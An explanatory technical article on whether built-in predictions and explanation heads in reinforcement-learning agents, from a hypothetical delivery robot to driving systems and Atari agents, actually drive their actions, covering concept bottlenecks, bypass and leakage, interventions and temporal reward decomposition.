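# Whether an agent's built-in predictions faithfully reflect what drives its policy

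## What it means for a prediction to reflect what drives an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Most current agents are neural networks, and a person cannot tell from the numbers inside such a network why it chose one action over another. One remedy is to have the agent output predictions in human terms along with its actions. For example, a game-playing agent might predict the rewards from its next few moves, and a driving model might write a sentence about the road before it steers. How much these predictions help someone supervising the agent depends on whether the agent actually bases its actions on them.

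Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork in a corridor. The left branch is shorter and almost straight ahead, while the right branch is a detour. A screen on the robot shows either "obstacle ahead" or "clear", and then the robot turns left or right. According to *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an overseer would like to be able to reason from such a display that the robot changed direction because it met an obstacle, or that it should have detected one and did not.

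The robot's policy is the function that turns what it observes, here a camera image, into an action. Many policies work through Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now, with later rewards discounted:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r₀, r₁ and so on the rewards at successive steps, E the expected value, and γ a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The robot computes one Q-value for "left" and one for "right" and takes the action with the larger. A Q-value is already a prediction, but not a very readable one. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With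 γ at 0.95 the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, but a person can't tell from those two numbers that the first route gives a single late reward and the second gives smaller rewards along the way.

To get a more readable output, engineers add a prediction head, a part of the network that takes its internal features and outputs a named quantity such as the probability of an obstacle. They can add the head to an agent that already performs well and continue training it, as Towers and colleagues did when they made pretrained Atari agents output their expected rewards step by step.

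### Accurate, used, complete

If the robot's screen is right every time, its predictions are accurate. Accuracy is the easiest property to check, since anyone can compare the screen with the corridor, but it doesn't show how the robot decides. Perhaps the staff who set up the training corridors always put yellow tape on the floor in front of an obstacle, and the policy learned to turn right at yellow tape. As long as tape and obstacles appear together, the screen and the turn agree. If someone lays tape in an empty corridor, the screen shows "clear" while the robot turns right.

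A robot uses a prediction when its action depends on that prediction, meaning that if the output had been different and everything else the same, the robot would at least sometimes have turned the other way. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. A robot that drives into a crate because its prediction head output "clear" did use its prediction, and the log explains that crash better than it explains any of the tape-following robot's correct turns.

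Predictions are complete when a person reading them can see everything the action depends on. Suppose the robot turns right whenever the head outputs "obstacle ahead", but also turns right when somebody is standing in the left branch, which the screen never shows. The prediction is accurate and the policy uses it, but an overseer could watch the screen for weeks without learning that the robot reacts to people.

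Robot policies in actual use can encode information accurately and still make little use of it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a scene fixed and changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0%. Yet in the two policies whose internals they examined, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to a network's features after training) identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The instruction did have some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence cut one policy's success on one group of tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. So it matters what the information is supposed to be used for, because here the wording affected whether the arm completed its task but had little effect on which object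 it picked up.

Probes, like built-in prediction heads, draw on features that the policy may or may not act on, and they can also miss features that it does act on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both problems in an image network that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts representing objects, but changing those parts no longer altered the network's answer. In the middle layers, changing them did alter the answer, but the probe recovered the count poorly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a general limit of probing that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes.

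### Plausible and faithful explanations

Someone watching the tape-following robot would find "it turned right because of the obstacle" convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

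Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model. Showing that users do better work with the explanations than without them is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

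Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other. This applies to built-in predictions because designers tend to present them as explaining themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, so they call for assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model or range of inputs. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

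### How predictions connect to actions

Much depends on how the prediction is connected to the action. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, describes three arrangements that recur in agents. In the first, a parallel head, the prediction and the action are both computed from shared features, and neither feeds into the other. The agent in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) is of this type. It outputs a short text about its position, goal and inventory, which the paper offers as a readable account of its beliefs, but the policy never receives the text. In the second, a bottleneck, the network computes the action only from the predictions, as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concepts (named properties such as "obstacle ahead") and f turns the concepts into an action.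 *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) uses a design of this kind because predictions made beside the action cannot soundly explain it, since the agent may not consider them. The third adds a side channel to the bottleneck, which also carries unlabelled information to the action. Designers add it because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task needs. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that the wider the side channel, the less the policy has to rely on the concepts, and *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) points out that in the extreme case it need not rely on them at all.

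### Bypass and leakage

Completeness can fail in two ways, and mutual information distinguishes them exactly. The mutual information of two quantities, I(A;O), is the number of bits each provides about the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The conditional form, I(A;O|P), is the number of bits O provides about A once P is known.

Let A be the robot's action, O its observation and P the predicted values. In a bypass, information reaches the action without passing through the predictions, so the action still depends on the observation once the predicted values are fixed, and I(A;O|P) is above zero. For the robot that reacts to people, suppose half of all forks have an obstacle and, independently, somebody stands in the left branch half of the time. When the screen shows "obstacle ahead", the robot always turns right, and the camera image adds nothing. When it shows "clear",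 the robot turns left or right equally often and the image fully determines which, so the image adds one bit. I(A;O|P) is therefore half a bit on average. The image provides about 0.81 bits about the turn in total, so the prediction accounts for well under half of the information that decides the action, even though it is never wrong and the policy does use it. The prediction is a good guide to the action at blocked forks and a poor one at clear forks, the sort of graded verdict Jacovi and Goldberg have in mind.

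Written reasoning can have the same problem. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a driving model may write reasoning that is consistent at every step and with the manoeuvre, yet compute the manoeuvre without using that text.

A strict bottleneck rules out a bypass, because the action depends only on the predicted values and perhaps some random noise. But the overseer reads a word on a screen instead of the number the head outputs. Suppose the head outputs 0.90 when there is an obstacle, 0.10 when the way is clear and empty, and 0.30 when it is clear but somebody is standing in the left branch. The screen rounds both 0.10 and 0.30 to "clear", while the policy turns left at 0.10 and right at 0.30. This is leakage, which means that a prediction's exact values carry information beyond what the prediction is supposed to mean.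 I(A;O|P) is zero if P is the exact number, but it is half a bit again if P is only the word on the screen, and the robot behaves exactly like the one with the bypass.

Ordinary designs can produce such numbers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) explains that a predicted probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so its exact value unavoidably reflects other facts about the input. Accuracy checks can miss this because 0.10 and 0.30 both count as a correct "no". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows two models with essentially the same concept accuracy, only one of which leaks, and proposes leakage scores to detect the difference.

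Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the fault to the training objective. It pushes a unit trained to predict a concept to encode all of that concept but doesn't keep other information out, so in the worst case the unit could encode the entire input. They propose the condition I(Z;X|C) = 0, where Z is the unit's value, X the input and C the true concept. Under this condition, the input can affect the value only through the concept. The condition doesn't involve the action, so a unit can violate it by carrying extra information that the policy never uses. Prediction errors also count as violations, because when a head outputs "obstacle" for a shadow, its value depends on the shadow and not only on whether an obstacle is present.

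### Interventions

If tape and obstacles always appear together, observation alone cannot distinguish the tape-following robot from one that uses its prediction. Telling them apart requires an intervention, which means overwriting a prediction or an input and observing how the action changes. Koh and colleagues introduce the idea with a radiologist who asks whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. She edits the predicted value and lets the model recompute its answer. Her edit changes a number inside the model, so the result doesn't show what would happen to the knee.

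For the robot, the engineer replaces "obstacle ahead" with "clear" and leaves the camera image alone. If the robot now turns left, its policy was using the prediction at that fork. The edit can never change the robot's turn if the prediction comes from a parallel head, but it might if there is a side channel. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) observes that interventions on concepts often leave the side channel unchanged, which can weaken their effect. Repeating the edit over many situations shows how often it changes the action. *Prism* (2026) tested game-playing agents this way, replacing the concept assigned to a position with five alternatives in each of 500 positions and counting how often the chosen move changed.

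To test for completeness, an engineer holds the prediction fixed and changes something else. If somebody steps into the left branch and the agent's turn changes while the predicted value stays the same, there is a bypass. To test for leakage, the engineer keeps the word on the screen the same, changes the number behind it from 0.10 to 0.30, and checks whether the behaviour changes. When the suspect information has no output of its own, researchers can erase it from the network's features and watch the behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models and found that they often don't use information that a probe can easily read.

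If overwriting a prediction doesn't change an agent's behavior, the policy may still use the information in it, because other predictions may carry the same information. Good results can also mislead. Parisini and colleagues replaced predictions with true values and found that a fall in task accuracy reliably indicates leakage, but a model that responds well to the corrections may still leak. This is partly because a leaky prediction has no single value that means only "clear". To overwrite "obstacle ahead" with "clear", an engineer has to write either 0.10, which sends the robot left, or 0.30, which sends it right. Almudévar and colleagues describe the usual practice as using the 5th percentile of the values seen in the data for "absent" and the 95th for "present". For this robot the 5th percentile is 0.10, so it would turn left each time. The prediction would pass as used, but the test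 would never try the value that stands for a person in the way.

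## Predictions produced beside the action

A parallel head is the easiest readable output to add to an agent, because the part that chooses actions can stay as it was. The camera image x first passes through an encoder, the layers that turn pixels into a list of internal features, h = e(x). From there the network splits. One branch computes the action, a = π(h), and the other computes the prediction, p = q(h). Training adds their errors into a single loss, in which λ sets how much the prediction counts:

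L = L_action + λ · L_prediction

After each batch of examples, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight so that L falls. The weights in the action branch affect only L_action, so training changes them only to improve the action, and likewise changes the weights in the prediction branch only to improve the prediction. The encoder's weights affect both errors, and the prediction can influence the policy only through them. If engineers stop the gradient between the prediction branch and the encoder, the prediction no longer influences the policy.

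No term in the loss L compares the action with the prediction p, and p is not an input to the policy π. The policy may still rely on the same features as the prediction head, but the training doesn't require it to.

Suppose the delivery robot's encoder produces two features: o, which is 1 when there is an obstacle, and t, which is 1 when there is yellow tape on the floor. The head outputs σ(6o − 3), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is 0.95 for an obstacle and 0.05 otherwise. The action branch turns the robot right with probability

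σ(w·o + (6 − w)·t − 3)

With w = 6 the robot responds only to obstacles, and with w = 0 only to tape. In the training corridors o and t are always equal, so the expression in brackets equals 6o − 3 whatever w is. Every value of w therefore gives the same predictions, behaviour and loss, so the gradient doesn't push w towards any particular value, and nobody can infer w from a log of turns in those corridors. If someone lays tape in an empty corridor, the prediction head outputs 0.05 whatever w is, but the robot turns right 5% of the time with w = 6, 50% with w = 3 and 95% with w = 0.

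To tell these robots apart without changing the corridor, an engineer has to edit the shared feature, because overwriting the prediction has no effect. Setting o to 0 at a taped obstacle lowers both heads' outputs to 0.05, but only the obstacle-following robot stops turning right. This is harder in a real network, which seldom represents "obstacle" with a single feature.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi et al., 2026) compares a parallel head with a more direct connection, keeping the heads and their training the same. The models watch simulated pedestrians and forecast which of 24 places each one is walking to. The heads predict which places the pedestrian prefers and which ones the pedestrian believes are open. The parallel model makes its forecast from the raw features, while the direct model uses the heads' predictions and the pedestrian's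 current path. For unfamiliar pedestrians with unfamiliar beliefs, the parallel model picked the right destination 44.9% of the time after seeing the whole path and the direct model 55.9%, compared with 41.5% for a model trained without the heads. Marking a place as closed in the predicted beliefs made the direct model less likely to forecast it, but this edit cannot affect the parallel model's forecast. These models forecast other agents' behaviour, not their own actions, but the difference in wiring is the same as in an agent that predicts and acts.

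### Agents trained to explain their choices

Adding a head can greatly improve an agent, but the improvement doesn't show that the agent uses the head's output. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) placed agents in simulated rooms with four objects and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. For example, one object might be the only green one, while its other attributes also appeared on a second object. Some agents also learned to output short explanations. Before a choice, the explanations described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and after a choice they named the features that made it right or wrong. Agents trained with explanations solved over 90% of the tasks in both two- and three-dimensional rooms. Agents trained without them learned part of the task in two dimensions and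 stayed near chance in three.

The explanations could not have guided these choices directly, because the policy never received them. In the two-dimensional rooms, agents learned the task even when trained on only the explanations that follow a choice, and an explanation that comes after a choice can't have caused it. Lampinen and colleagues also gave agents correct explanations as inputs, but this did not help. Learning to predict explanations improved the features that the policy used. Explanations drawn at random, with no relation to the room, brought no benefit, so the content of the explanations mattered too.

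The same experiments suggest that agents can have information without using it. All the agents in the two-dimensional rooms had another head that reconstructed the image, so their features had to contain some information about each object's shape and texture. Yet the agents without explanation training learned to solve the position tasks, and partly the colour tasks, but generally not the shape or texture tasks. Among the agents that learned to explain, explanation errors fell substantially before the agents mastered the task, so for part of training they could produce much of the right explanation and still choose the wrong object.

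### A robot that estimates its own success

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robot policy that won the simulation round of a garment-folding competition, succeeding on 79.63% of its folds. Several heads estimate the chance that the attempt will succeed, how much of the task is done, the type of garment, and the distances between points that should meet, such as two sleeves. Other heads estimate those distances 30 frames ahead and how much the planned movement will change the chance of success. In the loss, the action error has a weight of 1 and the heads' errors have weights between 0.001 and 0.1, but all these errors help shape the shared features.

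For most of these outputs, the number itself is not used to compute the next movement. The success head also receives only the camera images, while the policy receives the positions of the joints as well. The head's estimated chance of success tended to drop sharply just as the arms were about to complete a good fold. This happened because an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, but a near miss can stay almost folded for many frames, so most of the "almost done" images in the training data came from failures. To counter this, Larchenko gave the last frames of successful attempts twenty times the usual weight.

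Two of the predictions do feed into the action, because Larchenko added connections for them. The policy needs the garment type as an input, so the system predicts it at the start of an attempt and gives that prediction to the policy for the rest of the attempt. The policy may still make little use of it. In early experiments, the robot sometimes made movements meant for another garment even though this input was correct. This happened visibly less after Larchenko fed the garment type into every layer of the action branch. The estimated change in success has a more direct role, because the robot generates two or three candidate movements and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The agent certainly uses this prediction, but the estimates had almost no correlation with what actually happened. Attempts with several candidates still did better than those with one, perhaps because the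 choice matters only at rare moments when the candidates differ a lot.

The success and completion estimates also help determine which recorded frames the policy trains on most often, so they influence how the robot behaves later, but they aren't used to compute its current movement. Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so it isn't clear how much any of the heads contributed to the result.

Researchers have tried to separate how much predicting future video helps robot policies during training from how much it helps at run time. *Fast-WAM* (2026) keeps video prediction during training but skips it at run time. Its controlled comparisons showed that removing the video training hurt performance more than skipping the video at run time, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). This would make the predicted video mainly a training aid. But *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*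 (2026) found that policies generalized less well if they did not model the future at all at run time. Most of the benefit remained when the video part of the network ran only once, without producing a clean picture of the future. These policies may therefore depend on a rough internal forecast and hardly at all on the finished video that a person would watch.

### Driving systems that plan without their displays

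Driving systems often produce outputs that people can read, such as a map of the road, boxes around other vehicles and forecasts of where those vehicles will go. In *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), the planner works without them. The system turns camera images into an internal grid of features laid out as if seen from above. Separate modules compute the map, the forecasts and the occupied areas from this grid, while the planner uses only the grid and data about the car itself. Operators can therefore switch off the other modules on the road, or run them only for safety checks and displays, without changing the plan. Weng and colleagues measured the system's speed with the modules off and found that it ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, an earlier system whose planner does use its perception modules.

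Leaving the modules out of training, however, made planning worse. In a version with the same wiring, the average collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64% without training on occupied areas, and to 0.60% without training on motion forecasts. Leaving out the map did not increase collisions, but the planned path strayed from the correct lane 3.03% of the time instead of 1.20%. As with the odd-one-out agents, learning to predict these things improved the shared features, and planning did not require the predictions afterwards.

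PARA-Drive's displays were about as accurate as UniAD's. With the same image encoder, PARA-Drive scored 0.37 on object detection and 0.71 on road mapping, while UniAD scored 0.38 and 0.67. Checking each car's display against the road would therefore not reveal which car's planner was connected to its perception modules. Weng and colleagues say their design preserves interpretability, which is true in the sense that people can still look at the map and the boxes.

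They also tested how well a planner works from readable outputs by taking away the grid and giving it either the predicted boxes or the unlabelled features behind them. The collision rate averaged 0.97% with the boxes and 0.14% with the features, so the boxes evidently left out information that mattered for planning.

All of these figures come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded drive and never let the system drive. *DriveTransformer* (2025) objected that such tests can't reflect actual planning ability. The objection applies to the collision rates but not to the wiring, which makes the plan independent of the display in any test. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a framework in which the mapping, tracking and occupancy modules pass their internal features, but not the finished map, directly to the planner. In *GGDriver*,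 Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a planner without any boxes, maps or other scene labels. It outscored every method they compared it with on a benchmark of unusual road situations, and it also drove in closed-loop simulation, where its own actions determine what it sees next. A car's driving skill is therefore poor evidence that it relies on a readable description of the scene.

Systems built on language models can have the same split. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, Omni-Q, with two sets of internal vectors. One set produces boxes around objects, and the other goes to a language model that writes out the trajectory. The sets exchange information before they separate, so the trajectory can benefit from what the network has learned about objects, but the language model doesn't receive the boxes. In open-loop tests, the collision rate rose from 3.79% to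 6.77% when Wang and colleagues trained Omni-Q without labels for objects and lanes. A related model with no box-producing part had a lower rate than either, at 1.90%. These comparisons show that object labels helped train Omni-Q, but they don't show whether its trajectory at a given moment depends on the objects it has boxed.

Written output can also be only partly involved in producing the action. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models, including one whose planner receives an internal vector from the language model rather than the text. That vector may still reflect the text, though across the four models, trajectories followed the written reasoning only weakly.

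### What shared features make likely

The argument for parallel heads is that the two branches are linked through the encoder they share. If training makes the encoder represent obstacles well, the policy can easily use that information. Larchenko argues similarly for keeping the success head inside the policy, since estimating success and choosing a movement require much of the same information about the scene.

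Lampinen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, from an experiment that closely resembles the tape-and-obstacle problem. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by following any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly went by colour. Those trained on explanations that mentioned only one property, such as shape, chose the object unique in that property more than 85% of the time, although the reward had never favoured it. In the robot example, training a head to report obstacles might likewise make the policy respond to obstacles rather than tape.

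This supports a claim about what agents tend to do, at least in simple tasks and with three training runs per condition, but it doesn't show what drove a particular choice. An agent that had learned to explain everything by shape would mention shape even when it chose by colour. The researchers could measure the tendency only because they built a test in which the properties no longer occurred together.

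An accurate head also shows that the information is available inside the network, which can help explain an accident. Suppose the delivery robot hits a crate while its screen shows "obstacle ahead". The shared features must have contained information about the obstacle, so the fault probably lies in how the policy used them, and more training in spotting crates may not help. This inference is stronger for a simple head than for one with many layers, which might extract information that the action branch cannot easily use. If the screen showed "clear", the investigator learns less. The robot may have failed to detect the crate, or its features may have held the information in a form that the policy could use but the head could not, as Huang and Chang found with probes of an image network.

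## Action values computed from predicted outcomes

An engineer can remove a parallel head without changing the agent's behavior. Some designers therefore make the agent compute its Q-values from readable predictions of what will follow each action, so that changing a prediction changes a Q-value and may change the agent's choice. In temporal reward decomposition, which Towers and colleagues developed and tested on Atari games, the agent predicts the expected reward at each of the next steps. In embedded self-prediction, which Lin and colleagues designed, the agent predicts future totals of named quantities, such as engine use or damage to a base.

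### Splitting the Q-value by time

An agent with temporal reward decomposition outputs N + 1 numbers for each action instead of a single Q-value. The first N are the expected rewards at the next N steps, already discounted, and the last is the expected total of everything later:

element i = E[γⁱrᵢ], for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

last element = E[the sum of γⁱrᵢ over all i ≥ N]

For the drone that can fly up to a treasure chest or down past four coins, with γ at 0.95 and N at 4, the numbers are:

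| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps and later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The sums are the Q-values, and a person can learn little from them alone. Without discounting, both routes give 4 points, so the drone prefers the lower route only because its rewards start sooner.

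Towers and colleagues prove that the elements add up to the Q-value by splitting off the expected reward at the current step, then the next, and so on N times, and leaving the rest in the last element. This works because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. The Q-value alone doesn't determine the elements, because a Q-value of 3.26 could come from a chest worth 4 points in four steps or from 3.26 points now. The proof concerns true expectations, whereas a trained network outputs estimates. But the agent computes its Q-value by adding up those estimates, so they account for it exactly even when they are wrong.

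Ordinary Q-learning moves the Q-value of an action towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation and a′ the best action there. Towers and colleagues found that a network did not learn the right forecasts if they added up its outputs and trained the total this way. This makes sense, since the error then depends only on the total, and a network that outputs 3.52 for "now" and zeros for everything else has the same error as one with the correct row. They therefore gave each element its own squared error, with these targets:

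- The target for element 0 is the reward r.
- The target for each element from 1 to N − 1 is γ times the preceding element of the forecast at s′.
- The target for the last element is γ times the sum of the last two elements at s′.

Suppose the drone has made its first move down and received no reward. Its forecast is now (1, 0.95, 0.903, 0.857, 0). Shifting these numbers one place to the right and multiplying by 0.95 gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), which is the row in the table. The targets always add up to r + γQ(s′, a′), so the total has the usual Q-learning target. The separate errors determine how that total is divided over time.

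To act, the agent adds up the elements for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Temporal reward decomposition is a bottleneck whose final step is addition, so anyone can calculate the effect of an intervention. The lower route leads by 0.27, so if an engineer overwrites the last coin's 0.81 with 0, that route's sum falls to 2.71 and the drone flies up. A large enough change to any single forecast always changes the choice, which is not true of a prediction that a neural network can learn to ignore.

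In Atari games, the timing of the forecast rewards often matches the pace of play. For one position in Space Invaders, Towers and colleagues found that the agent's forecast contained a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits a game where the player can only shoot an alien every so often. Their agents train on rewards limited to between −1 and 1, so when every reward is worth 1, the expected reward at a step equals the probability of receiving one. The forecast had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead but spread the fourth reward over steps 30 to 40, which suggests that the agent expected to hit another alien but could not predict exactly when.

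### Retraining an existing agent

To retrain published Atari agents, Towers and colleagues used QDagger, a method for passing on one agent's skill to another that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*. The existing agent serves as the teacher, and a network with N + 1 outputs per action is the student. The student trains for a million steps on the teacher's recorded play and then for 4 million steps on its own. In both phases, training reduces

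L = L_forecast + λ · H(π_T, π)

L_forecast is the forecast error, and π_T and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each action. H is the cross-entropy between them, which gets smaller as the student puts more probability on the teacher's preferred actions. The weight λ falls as the student's scores approach the teacher's.

Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor. In a run with N = 25, the student scored 399.0 in Breakout against the teacher's 386.9, 1,444 in Space Invaders against 1,324, and 2,756 in Ms Pacman against 2,433. Changing N made little difference, so the readable forecasts seem to barely lower scores in these games. They probably don't explain the gains, because the student had millions of extra steps of practice, and the students of Agarwal and colleagues, which made no such forecasts, beat their teacher in 75% of runs.

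The higher scores also show that the student is not a copy of the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues reduce λ so that the student can depart from an imperfect teacher. Two agents can also score equally and still choose different actions. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single training update changed a typical Atari agent's preferred action in about 10% of situations. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, the figure was still around 5%. Changes were more common when the best two actions had similar Q-values. Towers and colleagues found the student's Q-values close to the teacher's, but where two actions are nearly tied, even a small difference could reverse the choice.

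The forecasts therefore explain the retrained agent, not necessarily the original. If a company retrains a copy of its warehouse robot to get readable forecasts but keeps using the original, the forecasts show what the copy would have based its decision on. The company can avoid this mismatch by using the copy instead, provided it has tested the copy as thoroughly as the original.

### What the forecasts leave out

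The last element combines all rewards after the first N steps. If an agent expects the same reward r at every step, its Q-value is r/(1 − γ), and the part that comes after N steps is γᴺr/(1 − γ), so the last element's share is γᴺ. The agents that Towers and colleagues use for their explanations have γ = 0.99 and N = 40. With a steady reward, the last element therefore holds about 67% of the value, and the 40 separate forecasts cover the other 33%. N would have to be at least 230 to bring the last element's share below 10%. The share also depends on when rewards arrive. It is zero if the game ends within 40 steps, and 100% if the only reward comes after that.

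The agent's use of the last element is still visible, since the agent adds it to the others. But if two actions have the same 40 forecasts and differ only in the last element, a person can tell that one is better later on but not how. Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing in a position from the game Seaquest. Firing brought an expected reward slightly sooner, and then the two forecasts converged. Towers and colleagues concluded that the choice made no long-term difference, but a comparison of the next 40 steps can't establish this unless the last elements also match.

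They suggest looking further ahead by letting each element cover several steps. With 40 elements of five steps each, the forecasts reach 200 steps and the undivided share of a steady reward falls to 13%, but a person can no longer tell at which of the five steps a reward is due. In the drone example, grouping steps in pairs changes the forecast for the lower route to (0.95, 1.76, 0.81).

The forecasts also don't show which parts of the input produced them. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to use yellow tape to predict the penalty for hitting an obstacle. If someone lays tape in the left branch of an empty corridor, the robot predicts a penalty there and turns right. The overseer can see that the robot turned to avoid a predicted penalty, which is an improvement on the screen that showed "clear" while the robot turned anyway. But the overseer can't tell from the forecast whether the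 robot was responding to a crate or to tape.

To find out what a forecast depends on, Towers and colleagues use Grad-CAM, a separate tool for highlighting the parts of an image that most influence a chosen output. In one Breakout position, it highlighted the ball for the reward one step ahead and the bricks for the reward 40 steps ahead, as one might expect. In another position late in the game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and they could not explain why. The guarantee about sums doesn't extend to these highlights, which would need separate tests.

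The forecasts may also be wrong. Towers and colleagues compared the student with the teacher but did not check the student's forecasts against the rewards it later received. Training fits each forecast to the forecast one step nearer in the following situation, so the one for step 39 depends on a long chain of estimates. A wrong forecast explains a choice as well as a right one, because the agent added it up either way, but someone deciding whether to let the agent proceed needs accurate forecasts.

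People may also have trouble interpreting these forecasts. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms Pacman agents to pursue four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 participants to pick an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. One explanation was a chart and description of the next 40 expected rewards, which contain exactly the numbers that decide the agent's action. With it, participants were right 34.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Most of the advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life, whose goal they identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they just had to notice the sign. A video of a similar moment from the agent's training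 worked better, at 53.0%, although the agent does not use the video to choose its action.

### Combining predicted totals

Expected rewards show when something good will happen but not what it is. In embedded self-prediction, the designers choose a list of features that people understand. For Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, the features include changes in distance, speed and tilt, whether each leg is in the goal area, engine use, and a safe landing. For each action, a prediction network estimates the discounted future total of every feature, written Q_F(s, a). A second network, the combining function C, turns these totals into a Q-value:

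Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Because C is learned, it can weight the predicted totals differently or ignore some of them, unlike simple addition. Lin and colleagues point out that a designer could choose the reward as the only feature. The predicted total would then be the Q-value itself and would explain nothing about it, so the value of the explanation depends heavily on which features the designer chooses.

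The prediction network learns only from the features that the agent observes as it plays, while the combining function C learns only from rewards. The training algorithm holds the predicted totals fixed while it adjusts C. If the reward error could also change the prediction network, it might push extra information about the best action into the predictions, which is a common source of leakage. Separate updates remove this pressure, but the predictions' exact values may still carry information that their names don't suggest, and C can use it.

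Training is circular because the predictions describe the future under the agent's current policy, and the policy depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that training can still settle on the right answer in a version that stores values in tables instead of networks. In this version, a function h assigns every list of predicted totals to one of a finite number of table entries. The main condition, Bellman sufficiency, concerns any two situation-action pairs whose predicted totals are recalculated by looking one step ahead. If h assigns both results to the same entry, the pairs' Q-values, recalculated in the same way, must also be equal.

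Suppose the delivery robot's features are collisions and distance travelled, but its reward also includes a penalty for startling people. Two routes can have the same predicted collisions and distance even though one passes a crowded doorway. These features are not Bellman sufficient, and no combining function can recover the missing information. If the features are Bellman sufficient, and the usual conditions for Q-learning and a technical condition on h also hold, the policy converges to the best possible one. For this to happen, the older copies of the tables, which provide the training targets, must be updated at long enough intervals. The predicted totals then come as close as desired to the true ones. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and in a game with too many situations to list, designers could hardly check whether the features are sufficient.

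Lin and colleagues trained their agents ten times in each of three domains. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agents' final scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary Q-learning networks. The third domain was Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built in StarCraft 2, where two players buy military units to destroy each other's bases. An agent with 17 features learned to win nearly 100% of its games against a fixed opponent, more reliably than either a version with 131 features or the ordinary networks. A network of the same shape that learned from rewards alone, with 17 unlabelled numbers in the middle, consistently failed. Learning to predict named quantities evidently helped the agent succeed with such a narrow bottleneck.

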